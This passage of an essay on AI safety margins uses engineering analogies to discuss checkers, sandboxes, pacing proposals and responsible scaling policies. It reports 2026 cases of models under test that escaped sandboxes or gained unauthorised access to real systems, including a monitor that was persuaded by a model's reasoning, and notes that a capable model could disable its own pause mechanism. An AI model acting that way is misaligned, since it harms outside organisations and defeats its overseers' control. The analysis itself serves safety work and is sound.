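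A test at the design load doesn't show whether a safety measure will fail suddenly beyond it. Suppose two checkers each catch 95 percent of the flaws that engineers plant in 48-hour code. On 60-hour code, the first catches 90 percent and the second only 20, perhaps because the programs are too long for it to read at once. Both meet the design basis, but only the first would give the company time to notice that it was getting worse. The company should therefore keep testing beyond the design load, and may prefer a checker that is slightly weaker at 48 hours if it fails gradually.

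Raising the load only finds failures of a kind the engineers already test for. They can look for other kinds by supposing, in turn, that each condition in the design basis is false. If a sandbox depends on having no internet connection, they could connect a copy to a simulated internet and see what the model does and whether any alarm goes off.

Separate layers help only as far as they fail for separate reasons. Take again two barriers that each fail once in 100 attacks, and so together once in 10,000 if they are independent. If a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that defeats both, the chance of a joint failure is

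0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

or about 1 in 925. A third barrier with the same weakness improves this only to about 1 in 1,000. Halving the shared weakness, with just the original two barriers, improves it to about 1 in 1,700. A company whose checker and code-writing model come from the same family may therefore gain more from using a checker of a different kind than from adding another copy of the same one.

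Engineers also try to make failures slow and easy to see. Fukushima Daini, a sister plant 12 kilometres to the south, lost most of its generators and pumps to the same tsunami. One outside power line kept working, so the operators could still read their instruments. Over the next day and a half, the staff replaced damaged motors and laid nearly 9 kilometres of temporary cable, and all four reactors shut down safely. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, which could similarly give it time to respond during a theft. But somebody has to act on the warning signs. People watched the Tacoma Narrows deck heave for months without believing the bridge was unsafe.

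### Models under test that reached real systems

AI developers had their own failure of this kind in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which a Claude model under test reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. A third party had misconfigured the test environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, and the testers had deliberately left off the released models' safeguards against hacking.

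The assumption that the environment had no connection to the outside world was wrong. Leaving off the safeguards was reasonable only if that assumption held. The models' training not to harm people also gave less protection than usual, because they had been told that nothing around them was real. Three defences therefore depended on the network being isolated, and a sandbox strong enough for a model ten times as capable would have been equally useless with the connection open.

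Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In that case, the models overcame an existing barrier, so a larger margin might have helped.

In September, Anthropic's fuller analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth case. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* argues that this contradicts the company's July explanation, and mentions a monitor that the model's reasoning had persuaded.

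It is hard to blame everything on the misconfiguration, because in another incident the British government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there.

These failures were hard to spot. Anthropic found the first three by reviewing old transcripts. Its automated search of 141,000 transcripts initially missed the fourth, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and a wider search of 481 million found no others. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

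A developer could guard against the same mistake with little effort by having a program inside the sandbox try to reach a harmless outside address before every test, and cancelling the test if the program succeeds. This check would catch an open connection but not other false assumptions that may arise later.

### Whether steady progress makes a finite margin safe

Shah and colleagues think a finite margin can be enough even if assumptions can fail in ways nobody foresaw, provided that general capability grows fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase. Developers can then prepare for the improvements they foresee, test their safety measures on each new model, and correct mistaken assumptions as they find them.

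The approach can tolerate unexpected capability gains as long as models don't go from failing at a task to doing it reliably in one step, surprises are rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and each sudden gain is confined to a narrow skill. Narrowness matters because a model that suddenly becomes excellent at one part of an attack may still fail at the others.

Shah and colleagues accept that less predictable progress requires wider margins, and that beyond some point adequate protection costs too much. The earlier calculation for a checker shows how quickly the required margin grows. With median growth of fourfold and a standard deviation of one doubling, the company needed a factor of 20 to cover 99 percent of cases. With a standard deviation of two doublings it would need about 100, and with three, about 500.

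Smooth growth in capability doesn't guarantee that a safety measure will weaken smoothly. Bridge spans grew longer and decks lighter in fairly small steps, yet the way bridges failed changed abruptly. Similarly, a model's ability to recognise a test could improve a little with each generation and make no difference until it became reliable, at which point every test that relies on deceiving the model might stop working.

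Gradual growth in capability usually gives some warning before it breaks a design assumption. Several suspension bridges, including the Golden Gate, had swayed in the wind before the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, and engineers could have learned from this if they had taken it seriously. Gradual growth likewise gives AI developers a chance to discover a false assumption in time, but a safety margin is adequate only if they look for such signs and are willing to change the design when they find one.

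Continuous growth of this kind can also be fast. Shah and colleagues assume that capability grows smoothly relative to computing power and research effort, but allow that AI could do so much research that capability advances greatly within months. They expect AI to do much of the safety work too, so that the amount done between one level of capability and the next would remain large. This could hold for finding holes in a filter, but it is less convincing for building an isolated data centre, because builders and suppliers would not speed up nearly as much.

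### Whether alignment keeps up with capability

Nate Soares made a stronger objection in 2022. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence to end in disaster on the present course. He argued that at some point an AI's skills will start to work far outside the situations it trained on, but its alignment will not carry over. An AI can correct a false belief or a bad plan when its plans fail, but nothing corrects a goal that differs from what the developers wanted. His example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, and it produced general intelligence, which people now use for their own purposes, including contraception.

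On this view, a safety margin measured on today's models could disappear all at once, because the training that provides it would stop working just as the demands on it jumped. The experiments on Claude don't settle whether this would happen. Some alignment training carried over to a very different situation, but other attempts to shape the model's character changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. No experiment has tested a model much more capable than people.

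Gradual testing should catch many failures because developers, unlike evolution, inspect each model and retrain it when it misbehaves. But this works only if the failure appears while the model is still in a safe setting. Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, compares it to checking whether a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere by testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, and so on. Each successful test shows only that the dangerous level, if there is one, is higher than the level tested.

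Physicists at Los Alamos calculated that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, because burning air would lose energy faster than it released it at any temperature a bomb might reach. They therefore did not have to rely on a run of successful smaller tests. AI researchers have no comparably good theory for predicting how a trained model will behave in a new situation. Testing in small steps is still better than testing in large ones, since many failures are recoverable, but it gives little assurance against an unrecoverable failure.

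### Designing for any capability

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed dropping the assumption about capability. He asks designers to imagine that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. If it would then do something terrible, only its ignorance and weakness are keeping people safe, and he would treat that as a fault in the design. He compares this to rocket software that would crash when four planets lined up, which NASA would fix even if no such alignment was due for a century.

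The AI doesn't have to keep working well with unlimited power, and is allowed to stop instead. Programmers who plan to press a pause button if a model improves too quickly assume they will have time to press it. Yudkowsky would rather have the AI itself detect any new ability that nobody has checked and pause until somebody approves it. He accepts a finite margin as a second line of defence, in the form of containment sized to a realistic estimate of what the AI can do, but objects to relying on one first.

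The 2026 incidents were a small version of this test. The models gained internet access, which the testers believed they did not have, and used it to break into real systems. The testers might have found the weakness beforehand by asking what would happen if the models could reach the internet.

The test has serious problems as a standard that a design must meet. Nobody can confirm that a model would pass, because nobody can give it unlimited power and watch. A safe stop also has limits. Manufacturers rate each type of electrical fuse for the maximum current it can interrupt, and above that the fuse may burst and let the current continue. A program that detects new abilities could similarly miss one, or a sufficiently capable model could switch it off.

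In a comment on the essay's version on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, somebody called Paul questions whether an AI system with several parts must stay safe even if one part becomes all-knowing and the others don't. He considers that ambitious and possibly unnecessary, since he doesn't expect large gaps between the parts to open up unnoticed, and thinks designers can say fairly precisely how large a gap is safe. The reply is that the system should then measure the gap and shut down when it grows too large.

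Both sides could accept that design. A company could use the capacity curves of Engels and colleagues to size its checker for a stated gap, and the code-writing model would stop automatically when tests showed it had exceeded that gap. The company would use Yudkowsky's question to find assumptions, and the margin would cover those it couldn't remove.

### Risks that are not on the list

Safety frameworks mostly address dangers their authors have already identified. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a MIRI series, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept or included a plan to estimate the total risk. They compare the task to crossing a minefield. Most frameworks cover the mines people can detect, and some help to improve the detectors, but hardly any allow for mines nobody can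 detect yet. For example, Anthropic's March 2025 policy left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the company did not understand the capability well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding is no reason to leave a danger out, and that the assessment should show high uncertainty instead.

They also warn that, in an extreme case, when a system is very good at exploiting gaps, covering 99 percent of the ways to attack might stop only 1 percent of attacks. An attacker who probes at random finds a 1 percent gap once in a hundred tries, while one who can search everything finds it every time. Better models bring attackers closer to searching everything, so the same coverage protects less each year.

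Companies could object that any probability they gave for unknown dangers would be made up. Collman and colleagues answer that engineers should write down a number anyway and improve it as they learn, as NASA does for the chance of catastrophic failure. Such a guess could give false confidence, especially if a company chose it to justify a release.

A record of incidents would make the number less arbitrary. The petroleum industry separates risks that a company has formally documented from those it had not expected, and investigators try to move each new one onto the documented list. An AI company could do the same and apply an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's:

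chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / n

where n is the number of incidents so far and n₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. If a company has recorded 20 incidents and 6 kinds have occurred only once, about 30 percent of future incidents should be of a kind it hasn't seen. A company that gets such a result should not spend its whole safety budget on the kinds it knows.

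The estimate assumes that future incidents resemble past ones, so the true figure is probably higher when capabilities are growing fast. It also measures only how often new kinds of incidents occur, not how bad they will be. Still, it would give the company and its critics a specific figure to argue about.

### Systems that have to work the first time

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has criticised people who worry about AI catastrophe for rejecting the safety practices of other engineering fields. Byrnes, one of those people, worked from 2015 to 2021 at a firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. Such engineers know exactly what the device has to do and what conditions it will meet. They understand it well enough to predict its behaviour, and they check those predictions against extensive test data. The solar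 package worked on its first real use, although nobody could rehearse the flight.

Byrnes doesn't think anyone can do this yet for an AI that founds a company and runs it for years. In 1994 nobody could have written a specification for Amazon's cloud computing business, because it didn't exist yet. A list of prohibitions would not solve the problem, since a capable AI could find loopholes in the wording, and making it follow the spirit of a long list is no easier than making it follow the spirit of one rule. Yet he considers these practices the bare minimum for a system that gets only one chance, and concludes that developers are nowhere near having them.

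One commenter suggests starting with very high reliability on narrow tasks. Byrnes compares this to perfecting a car on a dry indoor track when people will drive it fast in cold rain. Another commenter points out that a data centre would run many copies of an AI, so engineers could build a reliable system from parts that sometimes fail. That works when faults are independent, but copies of one model share the same weights and may all make the same mistake.

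Byrnes seems to have the stronger argument about the AI as a whole, but Achiam's advice is more useful for the measures around it. A sandbox has a much narrower job than an AI that runs a company, and engineers can specify which connections the sandbox may allow and test each one. But they can't list everything a capable model might try, so the sandbox still needs a second barrier that works differently.

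Developers can also start predicting test results now. Before testing a checker on a new model, the team writes down what share of flaws it expects the checker to catch, which kinds it expects the checker to miss, and why. Suppose the team expects the checker to catch 95 percent of flaws and miss only subtle ones. The checker catches 96 percent, including the subtle flaws, but misses several obvious ones. It has passed the test, but the team was wrong about how it works, so the margin calculated from that understanding may be wrong too. The team should find out why the checker missed the obvious flaws before relying on it for a stronger model.

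## Limiting capability growth when the margin is used up

When a bridge becomes too weak for the trucks that use it and its owner can't strengthen it soon, the owner can keep the heaviest trucks off. In the United States, federal rules normally require an inspection at least every two years. Engineers use the results to calculate a rating factor:

rating factor = (C − D) / L

Here C is the bridge's capacity, D is the effect of its own weight and L is the effect of a standard legal truck, each adjusted by safety factors. If the result is below 1, the truck is too heavy for the bridge. The owner then has 30 days to post a weight limit, and must close the bridge if it can't safely carry 3 tons. About a tenth of the country's roughly 620,000 bridges have a posted limit.

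Engineers set the limit lower than the rating alone suggests, because they expect some drivers to exceed it. A standard American formula is

posted limit = W × (rating factor − 0.3) / 0.7

where W is the weight of the truck. For a 25-ton truck and a rating factor of 0.65, simple proportion would allow about 16 tons, but the formula allows 12.5. At a rating factor of 0.3 it allows nothing.

Some drivers exceed the limit by far more than any formula allows for. In Paoli, Indiana, in 2015, a driver took a truck weighing about 30 tons onto an 1880 iron bridge with a 6-ton limit, and the bridge collapsed. She told police she didn't know how many pounds 6 tons was. The limit can also be wrong. The Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh had a limit of 26 tons when it fell in January 2022 under a bus and a few cars. Federal investigators found that engineers had overestimated its capacity, and that a correct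 calculation would have led to its closure.

An AI company is in a similar position if its checker can no longer keep up and a replacement is months away. The company can hold capability constant or slow its growth. If the checker has two doublings of margin left and capability doubles every 3.6 months, the margin lasts about 7 months. Halving the rate of growth extends that to about 14 months without improving the checker.

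### Calls to slow down

OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. By late November, OpenAI had published losses for GPT-6.2 and a still stronger internal model. Some of the training for these models may have happened before the pause, so it is hard to tell how much the pause slowed the company.

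In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment now could greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, without halting training altogether.

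More specific proposals followed in November. The table compares Pachocki's with three others that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has discussed or put forward.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who checks | Easiest way round it | Notice it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss limit** | Pretraining beyond an agreed loss | Not specified | Improve models after pretraining | Months, if companies track their loss |
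| **Safety-case rule** | Development, once auditors reject the company's argument | Outside auditors | Make a persuasive but weak argument | Little, because the decision comes late |
| **Compute limit** | Computation spent on making models more capable | Outside auditors | Label that work as something else | None needed, because it applies at once |
| **Deployment lag** | Use of new models in AI research | Outside auditors, using computing records | Keep training an old model and call it old | The length of the lag |

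### A common limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The industry would then set the next limit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting further transformative capabilities when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki says he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them.

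At the 2026 rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI's loss would cross that range in about seven weeks. If the limit were 0.70 and a company needed nine months to test and build a new safety measure, it would have to start when its loss was about 0.82. Companies can anticipate such a limit and prepare in time, but only if they begin work at a much higher loss.

If one limit on loss applies to all models, their loss must also be measured in the same unit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per piece. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one splits it into 1,000 pieces and the other into 1,300. The first has a loss of 0.90 per piece and the second 0.69. If the limit were between those values, only the second would appear to have reached it.

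Even with a shared unit, a company could keep improving its models after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough that later training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap. They also want competent auditors to read the training code and data, and to run extra training to bring out any ability the company had hidden. Pachocki does not say who would do this. Larsen and colleagues still support his proposal, because developers could amend an imperfect standard and add limits on later training.

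In his reply, Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but said that a complete system would have to make up for the weaknesses of loss. He wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems build their own successors while people lose track of the process. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures that relate more directly to this concern: how much of AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee and intervene in what AI agents do, and how a company divides its computation.

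Measuring oversight is especially useful because it describes capacity, while loss describes only part of the load. A company could meet a loss limit exactly while its staff reviewed a smaller share of its agents' work each month. A rule that used both measures would detect this decline, but somebody would still have to decide how much oversight is enough.

### Stopping when auditors are not convinced

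Under a safety-case rule, before a company deploys a model, it must argue convincingly that the model won't cause harm or escape control. If outside auditors reject the argument, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their objections. The rule is attractive because it stops only the models that somebody has reason to worry about.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares the rule to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The driver might know exactly where the edge is and still go over because the brakes are weaker than expected. If a company needs six months to build a stronger sandbox and auditors object when the model is ready, the company will have to halt for six months to comply. The company would be under much the same pressure to carry on as the engineers at Quebec were.

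Westover argues that a rule limiting deployment would not be enough, even with a perfect test of whether a deployment is dangerous. Thieves could still steal an undeployed model or the methods for making it. The rule would also give companies a reason not to deploy models publicly or run them on tests where they might misbehave, so outsiders would know less about what AI can do.

Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve, so development would probably continue with official approval. The objection seems right for broad claims such as "the model won't try to escape control", but it is less persuasive for narrow ones that an auditor can test, such as "the sandbox has no connection to the internet". Westover still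 wants risk assessment to inform the pace of development in other ways.

METR's work at Anthropic in October 2026 shows that an outside checker can get extensive access even though the public may see little of the results. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and told METR that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. If auditors could halt a company's work based on such evidence, critics and competitors would have little chance to check whether the auditors had judged fairly.

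Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, as some bank supervisors have. They would report incidents and verify that the company kept its promises. Anthropic committed to this in September and has since begun working with such evaluators. This is better than a review every few months because evaluators inside the company can notice that a project has started before anyone writes it up.

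Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all. He notes that the company calling for a slowdown was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason to want evaluators whose access and income don't depend on the company they are checking, though it doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong.

### Limits that apply immediately

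Westover prefers limits that apply without anyone first having to judge a particular model. As a stopgap, the law could bar companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, or any model made after January 2026. It could also limit their computation for AI research to zero or to 10 percent of what they spend on computation at the end of 2026. Westover thinks the security failures and incidents of 2026 are already enough evidence that proceeding at full speed is unsafe.

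At METR's latest doubling time, a six-month-old model has about a third of the time horizon of the newest one. Under a six-month lag, the company's researchers would therefore work with noticeably weaker assistants, and staff would have six months to study each model before researchers used it, which is as long as our imaginary company needs to build a new measure. But the lag wouldn't stop the company from training stronger models, so a sandbox used for testing would have to contain each new one immediately. The company would also have to define how much extra training turns an old model into a new one.

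*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how to enforce a limit on computation. The company records every job its chips run, including who started it and which code and data it used. People and AI classifiers then sort the jobs into those that could make models more capable and those that could not. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor verifies them.

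In one example, a company without a limit spends 66 percent of its computation on making models more capable and 19 percent on serving customers. With a limit, it spends 20 percent on capability and 51 percent on customers. If capability growth slowed in proportion to the computation spent on it, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to about 12, and a margin of two doublings would last about two years. Growth would probably slow less than this, because researchers would cut their least useful experiments first.

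Dean and Larsen say a basic version of this system would not be robust enough, because a real slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They worry most about companies using computers that the records don't cover and classifying capability work as something else. They think extra safeguards could keep the error around 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total computation, a company that reported a share of 20 percent could have a true share of 26 percent, which is still far below 66 percent.

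One safeguard against mislabelling is to publish descriptions of, for example, 30 projects labelled as not improving capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the computation they use. If 10 percent of that computation were mislabelled, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project 96 percent of the time. If only 2 percent were mislabelled, the chance would be 45 percent for one report and about 91 percent over four reports. Somebody would still have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled.

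Deciding what counts as capability work may be the hardest part of limiting it, because safety research often makes models more useful as well. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capability work, since wrongly including an activity does less harm than leaving a loophole. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but they prefer a narrower one so that companies can use the rest of their computation for safety, and so that outsiders can keep using the models and learning what the models can do.

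The definition gives little weight to work that needs hardly any computation. This is sensible for most projects, but thinking of a better algorithm may take almost no computation. The limit should still hold back progress by slowing the large experiments that show whether the idea works, though perhaps by less than one would expect from the figures for computation.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

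A company that adopts any of these limits has to decide what to do if its competitors ignore them. Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to pause if adequate protections weren't ready. The new version kept the existing protections but moved some stronger future ones, including security against theft by governments, into its recommendations for the whole industry.

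According to GovAI, Anthropic gave two main reasons for changing its policy. If it paused development while others continued, less careful developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The old policy also discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive protections or a pause.

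The earlier promise was always conditional. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it lower its protections if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Before version 3.0, Anthropic started with strong protections that it could weaken if competitors didn't match them. It now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

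Under the policy, if a competitor has more effective protections, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is comparable. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will make the strong argument for safety that it recommends to everyone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz points out that the policy omits the case he considers most likely, in which a close competitor has weaker protections. He presumes that Anthropic would then proceed as long as it thought its own protections were sufficiently better.

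Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic decides for itself whether its argument is strong enough, and that the policy contains no test a model must pass before release. He fears that the company won't maintain the practical ability to pause if it hasn't promised to. That seems a serious point, because a company has to work out in advance which jobs to stop, who can order the halt, and how to keep serving customers in the meantime.

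The GovAI reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, disliked the change at first but became more positive. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement to a promise the company won't keep. They value the new risk reports, which cover some internal models and explain why the company went ahead. But they still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added openness.

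The argument that competitors would undo the benefit of a pause is sound for some safety measures and weak for others. Suppose a leading company is four months ahead and pauses for six. The world's next strongest model then arrives four months late, because a competitor catches up and continues. Outsiders could soon use that competitor's model to attack the leader's filters. But the leader's own oversight, such as its checker and sandbox, has to withstand only the models the leader runs, and the pause keeps those from becoming more capable for the full six months, whatever competitors do.

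A law that bound every developer would remove much of the difficulty. GovAI argued in early 2026 that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for one. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and give evaluators a permanent place inside the company. The law would also limit the overall speed of development, so that AI doesn't come to improve itself entirely without people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies should remain liable for harm even if they comply.

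*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation had largely stalled, although a Democratic Congress might pass a bill despite a reluctant White House. Until a bill passes, any limit shared by AI companies depends on voluntary agreement. At a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the possibility of a coordinated pause with rival companies, but *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) notes that agreement may be difficult. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that some kinds of coordination between companies raise legal problems and would need government support.

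### Stopping for too long, and starting again

Amodei opposes a complete stop because he wants the benefits of AI and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. Westover also lists the danger of pausing so long that an adversary gets ahead, but thinks the United States has room to slow down because it is several months ahead of China. He thinks the lead is larger than it looks because much Chinese progress draws on American work.

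The size of the lead limits how much time a country can gain by slowing down alone. With a six-month lead, American companies could stop for six months before China caught up, or work at half speed for twelve. Either way, their progress would be delayed by six months. They could gain more time only if Chinese progress also slowed, because of an agreement or because there was less American work to copy.

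Any pause could also end with a sudden jump in capability. Companies would have a reason to keep improving their algorithms even while a limit prevented them from using the results. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang, and warn that thieves could take it or that a company could apply it all at once when the limit ended. OpenAI's rapid improvement in 2026 may have been a natural example, if gw is right that the company suddenly put two years of accumulated research to use.

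The jump after a pause could be large. If a company trained no stronger model for a year but kept improving its algorithms and buying chips at the rates Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024, its next model could use about 12 times as much effective compute as its last. That is three times the increase that triggered new tests under Anthropic's first policy. A checker that was adequate at the end of the pause might fail on the first new model.

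Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang makes a pause harmful only if the faster growth afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. They would also limit research on better pretraining algorithms. The other proposals would also leave an overhang. Under a compute limit, a company could quickly move its chips from serving customers back to research. Pachocki's limit leaves a smaller overhang because training after pretraining can continue, but for the same reason it does less to limit capability growth.

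The effect of a pause depends largely on how the company uses it. If the company spends six months building and testing a better checker, it restarts with more capacity than before, but if it works mainly on algorithms, it may restart with a smaller margin than it had when it stopped. An agreement to pause should therefore specify what work must be done during the pause, as Pachocki's milestone does, and how fast companies may resume. They could take the twelvefold increase in two steps of about 3.5 times each, testing every safety measure after the first before deciding whether to take the second.
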